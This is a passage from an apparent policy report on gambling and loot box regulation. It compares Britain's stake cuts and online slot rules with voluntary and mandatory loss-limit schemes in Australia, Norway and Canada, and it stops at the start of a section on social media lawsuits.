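The newest rules focus on children. Brazil's law, in force since March 2026, bars companies from selling loot boxes in games that under-18s can play. Spilled's *Brazil bans loot boxes for anyone under 18 in landmark gaming law* reports fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, subject to a cap. Fines of that size give a large company much more reason to comply than it has in Australia or South Korea.

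In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would bar games from selling loot boxes to under-18s in the EU. Games would also have to show what their currencies cost in real money. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, thinks its effect on players depends most on how broadly the EU defines a game aimed at minors, which is still unsettled.

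According to Steininger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the industry objects that the proposal would restrict the core of the free-to-play business. Free games benefit the many players who never pay, and some of these games would have to find another source of income or close. But companies can still sell items directly, and Fortnite has earned billions of dollars mostly that way. Ukie's chief executive, Nick Poole, says he agrees that no child should buy a random item without a parent's knowledge or consent, but he would rely on parental controls, age ratings and spending limits to prevent it.

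A ban for minors also depends on knowing who is a minor. In the British audit of July 2024, 39 of the 100 games asked players to give their age or confirm that they were old enough, and none of the 39 verified the answer. Brazil and the EU will have to make companies either verify ages, which means collecting more personal data from adults too, or remove loot boxes from any game that children are likely to play. Removal is easier to audit because researchers can check whether a game sells loot boxes without posing as minors.

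## Effects of Great Britain's stake cuts and online slot rules

Most loot box rules give players information about a game without changing it. Great Britain has gone further with gambling by cutting the maximum stake per spin, slowing the games down and banning some of the effects that keep people playing. Each rule applied to every licensed company from a known date, so anyone can compare play before and after.

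### Roulette in the betting shop

A fixed-odds betting terminal is a touch-screen machine in a betting shop that offers roulette and similar games. Forrest and McHale (2017), in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, explain that the terminals spread from 2001, after a tax change made games with a small house edge more attractive to bookmakers. It was unclear whether the law on gaming machines covered them, so the regulator and the bookmakers' trade association agreed limits in 2003 to avoid a court case. A shop could have four machines, a customer could stake up to £100 and win up to £500, and each spin had to take at least 20 seconds. The Gambling Act 2005 put these limits into law.

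By 2016, British betting shops had 34,684 terminals, which brought in more money than the betting did. The next most popular gambling machines had a maximum stake of £2, according to *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018), a comment from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

A roulette wheel with 37 numbers pays out as if it had 36, which gives a house edge of 1/37, or 2.7%. At one spin every 20 seconds, a customer can play 180 spins an hour:

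£100 × 180 × 2.7% = £486 an hour

Only about 6% of roulette spins had a stake above £50, and the average session lasted around ten minutes. But roughly 200,000 sessions a week ended with the customer down more than £100, including nearly 2,900 with a loss of more than £1,000. Forrest and McHale cite a study of loyalty card holders in which the people who lost most did not have higher incomes than other players.

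### The £50 rule

From April 2015, anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 on a spin had to log in to an account or get approval from staff at the counter. The government hoped this small obstacle would make people think. On the five-step scale it was a changed default, since customers could still stake more by taking either step.

Forrest and McHale studied weekly data from the machines' manufacturers, from 14 months before the rule to 18 months after it. The number of roulette spins above £50 fell by 45% immediately and was 58% lower by the end of the study period. Most customers who had been staking more than £50 seem to have treated £50 as a fixed limit rather than give up their anonymity.

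Gamblers didn't stake less money overall, though. By October 2016, the amount staked each week on spins above £50 had fallen by about £153 million, while the amount staked on spins between £30 and £50 had risen by about £159 million. Someone who used to bet £100 on one spin could bet £50 on each of two spins, which took an extra 20 seconds. Sessions of more than 45 minutes became more common.

Smaller stakes can also lead people to make riskier bets. Forrest and McHale give the example of a man who finds a spin exciting only if he could collect £200. With a £100 stake, he can bet on the even numbers and has a 51% chance of losing everything. With a £50 stake, he has to spread the money over nine single numbers to be able to collect £200. If he does this twice, he has a 57% chance of losing the whole £100.

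It is unclear whether the rule made heavy losses more or less common. Sessions that lost between £100 and £1,000 were 6% to 8% more frequent at the end of the study than just before the rule, but they had already been becoming more frequent. Compared with a continuation of that earlier trend, the rule reduced heavy losses by 4% to 10%. Forrest and McHale think the true effect was probably close to zero.

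### From £100 to £2

Campaigners wanted a much lower limit. Derek Webb, who had made a fortune by inventing casino table games, funded the Campaign for Fairer Gambling. Newham, in east London, led 93 councils in asking the government for a £2 maximum, and MPs from several parties also pressed for it. Bookmakers warned that a £2 limit would close thousands of shops and eliminate up to 21,000 jobs. The Gambling Commission advised a limit of £30 or less for roulette. In May 2018 the government chose the £2 limit.

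The Treasury also stood to lose revenue from the stake cut, because it took 25% of what customers lost on the terminals, or around £450 million a year. In the October 2018 budget, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, scheduled the cut for October 2019 and raised the tax on online casino games to cover the lost revenue. Tracey Crouch, the minister responsible for gambling, resigned over the delay. MPs threatened to amend the budget legislation, and within two weeks the government brought the date forward to April 2019.

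Public pressure therefore mattered a great deal, but it worked through Parliament. The terminals were the bookmakers' best product, and no large group of customers refused to use them.

The table shows why a £2 limit was harder to get around than a £50 one. It assumes an hour of play at the highest stake and the fastest legal speed. The house edges for slots are only examples, since they vary by game.

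| Game | Highest stake | Total staked in an hour | House edge | Expected loss in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal roulette, original limit | £100 | £18,000 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Terminal roulette, staying within £50 | £50 | £9,000 | 2.7% | £243 |
| Terminal roulette since April 2019 | £2 | £360 | 2.7% | £9.72 |
| Slots on the same terminals | £2 | £2,880 | 10% | £288 |
| Online slots since 2025, age 25 and over | £5 | £7,200 | 5% | £360 |
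| Online slots since 2025, age 18 to 24 | £2 | £2,880 | 5% | £144 |

Staking £100 on roulette at £2 a spin takes 50 spins, or almost 17 minutes. Someone who used to stake thousands of pounds in an hour can no longer do so on roulette. But the same terminals also offered slots, which already had a £2 limit and could spin every 2.5 seconds. At full speed, those slots can cost a player about 30 times as much per hour as £2 roulette.

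### After the 2019 cut

Immediately after the new £2 limit took effect, Paddy Power and Betfred introduced games resembling roulette that let customers stake far more. They withdrew the games within days, after the Gambling Commission intervened.

The University of Birmingham, whose researchers worked on the national gambling surveys, says the terminals' gross gambling yield fell by 45%. The yield was £1.82 billion in 2016, so a fall of that size would mean customers lost around £800 million a year less on the machines. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the 98% fall in the most a roulette player could expect to lose, because most players had never staked close to £100 and some of those who had could switch to slots.

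Many customers probably switched to faster games after the stake cut. By early 2026, the average machine session in the large betting shop chains had 132 spins, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). At 20 seconds each, 132 spins would take 44 minutes. Sessions averaged about ten minutes before the cut, and fewer than 3% now last more than an hour, so customers must be playing mostly faster games.

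The same chains, which have about 90% of the market, took £276 million from machines between January and March 2026. That suggests around £1.2 billion a year for all betting shops, a third less than in 2016 before adjusting for inflation. The number of shops has also fallen by more than a third, to 5,510 in spring 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission*). The average shop therefore takes about as much from its machines as the average shop did before the cut, perhaps because weaker shops closed.

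The cut contributed to the closures. William Hill blamed it in July 2019 when it announced plans to close about 700 shops. But March 2025 marked the eleventh yearly fall in shop numbers in a row, according to Focus Gaming News' *New data shows 7.3 per cent rise in British gambling yield*, so the decline began years before the cut. The pandemic then shut every betting shop in March 2020, which left less than a year of normal trading under the new limit for measuring its long-term effect.

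The same problem affects claims that gamblers simply moved elsewhere. *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn* (Evans, 2026) reports that machines in adult gaming centres, the high street arcades that also offer £2 slots, took £761 million in the year to March 2026, up 11%. Online casino games took £5.7 billion, up £736 million, according to *Industry Statistics 2026* (Davies, 2026). Some of that money may once have gone into the terminals. But online gambling was already the largest and fastest-growing part of the industry when the government announced the cut, and most of the latest growth came six or seven years afterwards.

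Nobody seems to have measured how the stake cut affected harm. The University of Birmingham credits the cut with reducing harm but gives no figure. Official surveys track symptoms of problem gambling, but the Gambling Commission has since replaced the older health surveys with one that is better at finding online gamblers. The new survey may record more problem gambling for that reason alone, so comparing the two can't show whether harm rose or fell.

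### Slower slots online

The government's stake cut applied only to terminals, so people could still play online slots on their phones at any stake and speed. Since October 2021, the Gambling Commission has required each online slot spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay and the buttons that let players cut a spin short. Online slots can no longer play winning sounds or animations when the payout does not exceed the stake, which misled players in Dixon's laboratory. They must also show players how long they have played and how much they have won or lost.

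These are clear corrections, because players cannot switch the banned features back on. The Commission itself concluded that play became less intense and that people didn't raise their stakes to compensate. That is encouraging, since raising stakes was the obvious way to offset slower play. But the rules took effect together, so it's hard to say which of them helped.

In January 2025 the Commission extended the ban on autoplay to other online casino games and required each game to last at least five seconds. Online roulette can still run four times as fast as roulette on a betting shop terminal, and the law sets no maximum stake for it. Someone who bets £100 every five seconds has an expected loss of £1,944 an hour. Roulette players can therefore lose far more on a phone than they could on a terminal, even before Parliament cut the maximum stake in shops to £2.

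Some of the online rules will also apply to physical machines. From June 2027, new machines in the main high street and casino categories cannot have turbo play or early-stop buttons, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. Existing machines are exempt, so customers may keep using the faster ones for years.

### The 2025 stake limits

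Great Britain had no legal maximum stake for online slots until 2025. Flutter, one of the largest gambling companies, had set its own £10 limit in 2021, after the government opened a review of gambling law. In 2023 DCMS, the government department responsible for gambling, asked for views on a limit between £2 and £15. About two-thirds of respondents wanted £2 or less, while nearly all the gambling companies wanted £10, according to DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024). DCMS chose £5, the same as for slot machines in casinos, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24, arguing that younger adults have higher rates of problem gambling and usually less money. The £5 limit took effect on April 9, 2025, and the £2 limit on May 21.

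The limits changed little for most players. Fewer than one in 100 spins were above £5. About 20% of customers had placed at least one such spin in the past year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 and over staked above £5 on most of their spins. DCMS still expected the limits to reduce slots yield by £166 million a year, or 5.2%, because the largest bets bring in a disproportionate share of it.

Slots yield has instead continued to rise. The table compares the last three months before the limits with the same months a year later. The figures come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026 (published May 2026)* (2026) and cover companies with about 70% of the online market.

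| Online slots, January to March | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross gambling yield | £689 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Active accounts in an average month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Yield per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p | +5% |
| Yield per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 | +6% |
| Sessions | 172 million | 202 million | +18% |
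| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | −12% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million | −12% |

Some companies changed how they measure sessions during the year, so the apparent improvement in the last three rows may not be real. If a company starts counting a short break as the end of a session, the same evening of play becomes two shorter sessions, each with a smaller loss. This change doesn't affect the other rows, which show more people playing and a higher average loss per account.

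The Commission doesn't publish the total amount staked, so the cause of the rise in yield per spin is unclear. People who bet small amounts may have raised their stakes or moved to games with a bigger house edge. An average also can't show whether the heaviest losers are losing less, which was the purpose of the limits.

The limits may still have reduced yield, even though it rose by 12%. If they did cut it by 5.2%, it would otherwise have grown by about 18%. That is possible, but yield from online gambling as a whole had grown by 13% in the year before the limits, so they probably cost the companies less than DCMS forecast. One likely reason is that a player who used to stake £10 can now make two £5 spins in five seconds, much as people split their £100 roulette bets in 2015. In this respect the £5 limit is more like the £50 rule than the £2 limit on terminals.

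### The missing comparison group

None of these comparisons includes a similar group of gamblers who kept the old limits, because the rules covered the whole country at once. Researchers therefore have to guess what would have happened without the rule, and the conclusion about heavy losses under the £50 rule depended on that guess.

The effects of other changes can also be mistaken for those of the rule. The tax on online casino games rose to 40% in April 2026, according to Amusement Network's *Gambling Commission signals “significant change” ahead for land-based sector*. Online casino games still took £1.6 billion between April and June, but companies may have responded to the tax by changing their odds, bonuses or advertising, so those figures provide little evidence about the effect of the stake limits. The Commission has also stopped publishing its quarterly data on spins and sessions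 after the January to March 2026 release.

Totals also don't show whether individuals switched from the terminals to online slots. They would look the same if one person gave up the terminals and another took up online slots.

The £2 limit for younger adults could help avoid some of these problems. People aged 24 and 25 are similar in most respects, but only the 25-year-olds can stake up to £5. Online companies know their customers' ages, so they could compare the two groups' losses before and after May 2025, and check whether people start losing more when they turn 25. These comparisons would test the difference between a £2 limit and a £5 one, but not the effect of having a limit at all.

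The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating the online stake limits alongside several other new rules. It has surveyed and interviewed gamblers, asked young gamblers to keep diaries, and obtained data from some gambling companies. Sutcliffe (2026) wrote in *Evaluation update* that the Commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026, but that the report would not give a definitive verdict on the reforms as a whole. DCMS had already said that it could not accurately estimate how much a stake limit alone would reduce harm in the population.

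### Choice, jobs and unlicensed sites

Gambling companies told DCMS that a low limit would spoil the game for customers who can afford to bet more. This is a fair objection, because the limits make no exception for someone who can prove that she is wealthy and has no gambling problem. The data suggest that few people lose much by it, since so few regularly staked more than £5. But the same data weaken the case for the limit as a protection. Customers whom the companies classed as high-risk also placed most of their bets at low stakes, where a £5 limit changes nothing. (Personal limits on losses can reach those customers, but they raise a different set of problems.)

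The warning about jobs was partly right. Thousands of betting shops have closed and their workers have lost their jobs, whatever share of the closures the stake cut caused. But people can spend the money they don't lose on gambling elsewhere, so these job losses don't show the effect on the whole economy. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the University of Glasgow estimated that the government's later reforms, including the online stake limits, would have a limited economic impact, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study*.

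It is harder to assess the warning that strict rules drive people to unlicensed sites, which ignore the limits and offer no protection. After the £50 rule, Forrest and McHale found no sign that gamblers had moved online, because almost all the money withdrawn from larger bets went into slightly smaller ones on the same machines. That finding is weak evidence about the online limits, since someone already playing on a phone can reach an unlicensed site in seconds. The Gambling Commission published several studies of the illegal market in October and November 2026, using financial transactions and consumer surveys, but it is still developing its methods for tracking the market's size, according to its *Blog posts*.

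The rise in licensed slots yield rules out a mass departure from the licensed market, but some of the people who used to stake £20 or £50 a spin may still have left. The limit was most likely to affect them, and they are so few that their departure would be hard to see in a total of 25 billion spins.

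## Voluntary and mandatory limits on gambling losses compared

Under pre-commitment, a player sets a limit on money or time before play begins, when she isn't yet trying to win back a loss. A limit on total losses could help her whatever stake she prefers, while a limit on each spin does little for someone who loses her rent in small bets. Most governments that have tried pre-commitment made it voluntary, and a few made it a condition of playing.

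### How a limit follows a player

Pre-commitment needs a card or an account, because a machine that can't identify the player can't count her losses on other machines. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) describes the system used in the Australian state of Victoria. The player collects a YourPlay card, chooses a PIN and can set a limit on her losses, her time or both. She puts the card into a machine when she plays, and a central system adds up her losses at every venue in the state.

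Suppose a player sets a limit of A$100 a day and loses A$60 on one machine. If she uses the same card on another machine, she has A$40 left. Warnings appear when her losses reach A$75 and A$90. At A$100 the machine suspends play and shows two buttons, "Stop playing" and "Continue playing". If she presses the second, the game resumes, much as a teenager could enter a passcode to continue after TikTok's 60-minute prompt.

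A gambler can avoid a voluntary loss limit by taking her card out and playing without it, or by picking up a second, anonymous card. Making the card compulsory prevents the first, and allowing only one card per person prevents the second. Neither rule stops her from setting a limit so high that she never reaches it.

Online gambling companies can enforce a limit without new equipment because every customer already has an account. Most online limits apply to deposits rather than losses, so someone who deposits £50 and wins £500 can lose all £550 without exceeding a £50 deposit limit. They can also open an account with another company, which won't know about the limit.

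### What happened when limits were optional

When the Victorian Government announced YourPlay's launch in *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (2015), it expected one in three players to use a pre-commitment system, based on a survey published the same day. Two years later, according to Whetton and colleagues, sessions with a YourPlay card accounted for 0.01% of the money staked in Victoria's hotels and clubs, or A$1 in every A$10,000. Similar voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%, and the evaluators thought YourPlay could have reached 1% to 5%.

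The venues deserve much of the blame. Researchers posing as customers tried to join YourPlay on 157 visits. They got a working card with the limit they had asked for on 24 visits, a card that didn't work on 31, and no card on 58. Many managers said they supported the scheme, partly because it helped them resist stricter measures such as compulsory limits or a maximum bet of A$1.

Better service would not have persuaded everyone to use YourPlay. Most gamblers approved of setting limits, but those who knew about YourPlay often said they gambled too rarely to need it or had no gambling problem. Many thought it was for problem gamblers, and some feared that using it would mark them as one. This is roughly what economists would expect if people underestimate their self-control problems, although many who declined were probably right that they didn't need a card.

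About a quarter of YourPlay users said it made sticking to their limits easier. But the scheme cost A$57.1 million over its first five financial years, including setup, which is a lot for so few users.

Melbourne's casino, Crown, accounted for 98% of all YourPlay sessions in 2018. A card with a limit set switched some of the casino's machines into "unrestricted mode", which removed the caps on bet size and spin speed and the ban on autoplay. Many customers therefore set a limit to use this more dangerous mode. In January 2019 the median daily loss limit on YourPlay cards was A$50,000, and the most common was A$1 million.

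An ordinary Victorian pub machine shows how little a limit of A$50,000 restrains anyone. The maximum bet was A$5, a spin could take as little as 2.14 seconds, and the house edge could be up to 13%:

A$5 × 1,682 spins × 13% ≈ A$1,090 an hour

At that rate, a player would need about 46 hours to lose A$50,000, and the limit resets every day. Bets on the unrestricted machines could be larger, but few people can afford to lose A$50,000 in a day on any machine.

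High limits set by a company also affect few customers. The online bookmaker bwin allowed customers to deposit at most €1,000 a day or €5,000 in 30 days. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, followed 47,000 customers for two years and found that only 160, or 0.3%, went over these limits. Those 160 bet more often and in larger amounts than other customers, and their betting looked slightly worse afterwards. bwin also let customers set a lower limit for themselves, and about 1.2% did.

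### People who set limits are different

Comparing people who set a voluntary limit with people who don't is a misleading test of whether the limit works, because the two groups would have gambled differently anyway. Some people may set a limit because they are already losing heavily, which would make limits appear to go with large losses. Cautious people may set limits they would never have reached, which would make limits look more effective than they are.

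Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, avoided this problem by assigning the prompt at random. They worked with a publicly owned gambling company from Åland, an autonomous part of Finland. New customers were asked to set a deposit limit during registration, just before their first deposit, or just after it, while a fourth group wasn't asked at all. Over 90 days, the researchers tracked the 4,328 customers who mainly played slots.

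| When the company prompted the customer | Set a limit | Of those, later raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 40.6% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% |

The prompt made people up to seven times as likely to set a limit. But it had no detectable effect on how much they lost, even among the most active tenth of customers, whose median loss was around 20 times that of the whole sample.

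The same trial shows that comparing customers who set limits with those who don't can be badly misleading. Among customers who had received no prompt and ended up losing money, those who set a limit and kept it lost nearly three times as much as those who set none. Among customers prompted at registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less. Taken alone, the first result could suggest that limits are harmful, and the second that they work well. The more likely explanation is that heavy gamblers sought out the tool, while light gamblers set a limit because the box was on the registration form.

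The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The prompts raised the share of people with a limit by about 29 percentage points, so even if limits cut losses by a fifth for the extra people who set one, average losses would have fallen by only about 6%. Gambling losses vary so much that a trial of this size could easily miss a fall that small. The researchers also couldn't see whether customers gambled on other sites. The trial tested a limit that customers could refuse, set at any amount and remove after a week's delay.

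Britain has nevertheless adopted a similar policy. Since October 31, 2025, online gambling companies have had to prompt customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit and remind them every six months to review their account. The Gambling Commission set a further change for June 2026, allowing companies to use the name "deposit limit" only for a cap on the total paid in, without subtracting withdrawals. A clearer definition should help people who want a limit. But customers can still decline one or choose a very high figure, and the Åland trial suggests that many more people will set limits while total losses barely change.

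Since May 2019, Australia has required online bookmakers to offer deposit limits and regularly prompt customers about them, according to *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2021). Each limit covers only one bookmaker, so a customer who reaches it can still bet with another.

### Norway took the machines away first

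In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in supermarkets, shopping centers and bus stations. As more people sought help for gambling problems, the government decided to give its own gambling company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly. Private operators challenged the decision in three levels of courts and lost. The government banned machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed all the machines a year later.

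Norsk Tipping introduced replacement gambling machines, called Multix, mainly from 2009, with about a fifth as many as before. Players needed a personal card, and the company capped losses at NOK 400 a day and NOK 2,200 a month, then roughly $65 and $350. Players could choose a lower limit but not a higher one. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, the machines also paid no winnings in cash and had toned-down lights and sounds.

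*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined 14 years of telephone surveys with figures from the regulator and earlier studies.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Played slot machines in the past year | 18.7% (2005–2007) | 1.5% (2008–2013) |
| Calls to the national helpline | 2,100 (2005) | 657 (2008) |
| What gamblers lost in total | NOK 11.7 billion (2005) | NOK 7.9 billion (2008) |
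| At moderate risk or with a gambling problem | 5.5% (2005) | 3.6% (2008) |
| Played in bingo halls | 1.7% (2005–2007) | 2.3% (2008–2013) |
| Gambled on foreign websites | 3.6% (2005–2007) | 4.2% (2008–2013) |

These changes are among the largest in any gambling reform, and the percentage fall in helpline calls was twice the fall in gamblers' total losses. Calls, losses and problem gambling in Norway had all fallen by 2008, before most of the new machines arrived. The removal of the old machines probably caused these declines, helped by the earlier ban on banknotes. The dates therefore don't support the common claim that Norway proves compulsory cards and loss caps work.

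The evidence for the cards and caps is that play stayed below its old level after slot machines returned to Norway. Only 1.6% of people played them in a year between 2014 and 2018. But Norway also had far fewer machines than before, in fewer places, so nobody can say how much of the decline the loss cap caused.

Researchers also disagree about whether problem gambling fell. SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban* compared one survey from before the ban with one from after it and found no significant change. Few people in any general survey have a gambling problem, so a survey can easily miss a real fall. The surveys that Engebø and colleagues cite also used differing methods. The figure they report rose again to 4.4% in 2010, fell to 3.0% in 2013 and rose to 4.5% by 2019, when many more Norwegians were gambling on their phones. The fall in helpline calls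 is stronger evidence, though only a small share of people with gambling problems call.

Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising* reports that a later survey found 23,000 Norwegians with a gambling addiction, half as many as four years earlier. Norway had restricted foreign companies' advertising and payments in the meantime, which may explain more of the fall than loss limits do. The survey also found that some of the games causing the most problems belonged to Norsk Tipping, despite its loss limits.

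### Compulsory cards with limits the player chooses

Opponents of compulsory cards most often cite the Canadian province of Nova Scotia. Its My-Play system became mandatory on video lottery terminals, which are similar to slot machines, in April 2012. The government withdrew the system in August 2014 and said that it "did not reduce play by people with gambling addictions" and that few players used its main features (Government of Nova Scotia, 2014).

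My-Play required players to use a card but did not require a meaningful limit. According to The Coast's *Liberals remove VLT tracking system*, players could set high limits and sign up for several cards. My-Play's failure is therefore good evidence against requiring only a card, but little evidence about whether a cap such as Norway's works.

The government's account of who stopped playing is also a bit odd. CBC News' *VLT cards that track gambling habits abandoned in Nova Scotia* (2014) reports that the government blamed My-Play for a C$47.5 million fall in revenue over two years. Mooney puts the fall at more than 20% and reports that the responsible minister, Andrew Younger, said the system had driven away casual players and tourists but not problem gamblers. Casual players usually provide a small share of gambling revenue, so either Nova Scotia's spent unusually large amounts or some regular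 players cut back too. Younger denied that the government wanted the lost revenue back. Global News' *NS gambling revenues jump 2 years after prevention program cancelled* (2016) reports that revenue from the terminals rose in each of the next two years.

Crown Melbourne's rules are stricter than Nova Scotia's. After a public inquiry into Crown's conduct, Victoria required everyone using the casino's machines from December 2023 to have a YourPlay card and set limits on both time and losses. A customer who reaches her limit can no longer get past it by pressing "Continue playing". She can't use any machine in the casino for 24 hours or seven days, whichever she chose, according to the Victorian Government.

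The lock-out seems to work nearly all the time. *Reasons for Decision* (2025), from the state's gambling regulator, the VGCCC, found that 22 customers were able to keep playing after reaching a limit in the first seven months. The regulator's censure of Crown was reasonable, but 22 is a small number compared with the more than 400,000 people who registered for cards in the first year.

It isn't known whether the limits are low enough to matter. Crown Resorts' *Crown Melbourne MTP Public Status Report* counts 264,672 YourPlay sign-ups in 2025 and says that fewer than 2% of customers with cards played for three and a half hours without a proper break. It doesn't give the limits customers chose, how many reached them or how much they lost. Crown could settle the question by publishing those figures in a single table. If the typical limit is still near A$50,000, almost nobody will reach it, however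 reliably Victoria's system enforces it.

Sweden has required online gamblers to set a deposit limit since 2019, also of their choosing. During the pandemic, from July 2020 to November 2021, it also capped deposits at online casinos at SEK 5,000 a week. The cap applied separately at each company, so someone with accounts at three casinos could deposit SEK 15,000 a week. Finland's state-owned operator, Veikkaus, could avoid this problem while it had a monopoly. It has required players to identify themselves on slot machines since 2021 and limits losses on its fastest online games. But it also removed thousands of machines, and the pandemic closed many of the rest for months, so the effect of the limits is hard to isolate.

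In 2018, Åland's gambling company, Paf, capped every customer's losses at €30,000 a year without being legally required to, and it has lowered the limit several times since. The cap reduced its revenue from the customers who lost the most. But Paf is publicly owned, and its owners may accept lower profits more readily than ordinary shareholders would.

### Tasmania and New South Wales hold back

In 2022 Tasmania announced the strictest scheme in Australia, which was a compulsory card with default loss limits of A$100 a day, A$500 a month and A$5,000 a year. The median YourPlay cardholder had set a daily loss limit ten times as high as Tasmania's default limit for a whole year.

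Tasmania has yet to introduce the card. The government commissioned an economic study, Deloitte Access Economics' *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025), and a month later announced other measures instead. These included facial recognition to enforce bans on individual gamblers, and permission for venues to have cash machines with a daily withdrawal limit. The treasurer, Eric Abetz, said the government would "continue to monitor progress interstate" on the card, according to Tasmanian Times (2026). Meg Webb, an independent member of the state's parliament, accused the government of abandoning harm minimization.

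New South Wales, the largest state, has also moved slowly. An independent panel recommended making accounts compulsory on all gaming machines there by 2028, according to Focus Gaming News. Some members disagreed. One complaint in the Independent Panel on Gaming Reform's *Panel feedback on draft recommendations* was that no venue had tried a statewide account system, so the panel had no evidence of its cost or its effect on jobs. In August 2026 the government left accounts up to each venue and let players keep using cash, according to Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*. The minister said he had no plans to make accounts mandatory soon, Shepparton News reported.

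The dissenting panel members had a point, since a statewide rollout is an expensive way to run a first test. But if each state waits for another to produce the evidence, none will produce it. Other jurisdictions have at least drafted laws. Victoria introduced a bill in November 2024 to extend compulsory cards and limits from the casino to hotels and clubs (Tonkin, 2025, *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024*). The Australian Capital Territory followed in October 2026 with a bill that would require a verified account and a loss limit for every player (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*).

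### Cost, privacy, revenue and other gambling

Fitting card readers to thousands of old machines is expensive. My-Play cost about C$20 million, or C$9,000 a machine, by Mooney's account. Most of this is for equipment, which a government has to pay for whether or not anyone uses it. A voluntary scheme can therefore cost nearly as much as a compulsory one and do far less. Victoria has already paid for its readers, so the case for a compulsory scheme is stronger there than in New South Wales.

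Privacy is a harder problem. Venue staff told Whetton and colleagues that many gamblers took the slogan "track your play" to mean that the government would be tracking them, and some worried about their welfare payments. Anonymous cards would reassure these people, but anyone could get around a limit by collecting several. To apply one limit everywhere a person gambles, some organization has to know who she is and how much she has lost. A law can restrict who sees these records and how they are used, but gamblers would have to trust the government to obey it.

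Loss limits are meant to reduce what gamblers lose, so some of the lost revenue behind the objection is a sign that the limits work. The objection is stronger when a limit drives away people who were gambling happily within their means, as Younger said My-Play did. A card that takes two minutes to get would drive away fewer of them than one that requires a form and a staff member who knows how the system works.

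Revenue also depends on whether competitors face the same rule. The Star, Sydney's older casino, had to introduce compulsory cards and cash limits in August 2024, while the city's pubs and clubs did not. Its revenue was already 11% below the previous year's average and dropped a further 12% after the change, Focus Gaming News reported, with its machines under pressure from competitors. The casino had other troubles, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. In *Crown Melbourne Welcomes Carded Play Throughout Victoria* (2024), Crown Resorts praised the plan to extend cards to the hotels and clubs that compete with its Melbourne casino, where they were already compulsory. Crown's casino in Perth introduced compulsory cards and limits in December 2025, and Western Australia doesn't allow gambling machines in pubs or clubs. If revenue holds up better there than it did in Sydney, that would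 suggest that many of the Star's customers moved to nearby pubs and clubs.

Norway's slot machine ban offers the best evidence on how much gambling moves elsewhere. Slot machines accounted for 45% of Norwegians' gambling losses in 2005, about NOK 5.3 billion, and total losses fell by NOK 3.8 billion by 2008. If slot machine losses had nearly disappeared by then, losses on other games had grown by about NOK 1.5 billion, a little over a quarter of the amount once lost on slot machines. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the ban, and the total may miss money spent on foreign websites. Engebø and colleagues also cite a study of 1,293 former slot players whose gambling fell overall after the ban. But foreign websites were less convenient in 2007 than they are on a phone today, so a similar reform might now lose more players to them.

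### Which details made a limit bind

| Scheme | Must the player set a limit? | Who decides how high it can be? | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourPlay in hotels and clubs | No | The player | Press "Continue playing" or remove the card |
| My-Play, Nova Scotia, 2012–2014 | No | The player | Set no limit or get another card |
| Online gambling in Britain since 2025 | No, but companies must ask | The player | Decline, or use another company |
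| Online gambling in Sweden since 2019 | Yes | The player, except in 2020–2021 | Set a high limit or use another company |
| Crown Melbourne since 2023 | Yes | The player | Set a high limit or go to a pub |
| Multix, Norway, from 2009 | A cap applies automatically | The operator | Play another game or use a foreign website |

AIFS, an Australian government research institute, concluded that to work, a system has to cover every player across a wide area and the limit has to be binding and irrevocable. Crown's lock-out is binding and irrevocable, but only inside one building. The Norwegian machines met both conditions for one kind of game. They also had a low ceiling, without which the other two conditions achieve little, because a player may never reach a limit as high as A$1 million.

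On the five-step scale, YourPlay in pubs and Britain's prompts are optional tools. Crown's rule changes very little for a customer who sets a limit of A$50,000, although it looks stricter. Norway's cap is the only measure in the table that clearly counts as a correction. Tasmania's A$100-a-day limit would also have counted, as a changed default.

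## Lawsuits and regulators against addictive social media design

In August 2026, in the second week of a trial, Meta agreed to limit American teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the limit. It was the closest a large American social media company had come to the mandatory cap Norway put on its gambling machines.

Families, school districts and states have brought thousands of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, which owns YouTube. Governments in Europe, California and Australia have tried to change the same products through laws.

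### Suing over the design instead of the posts

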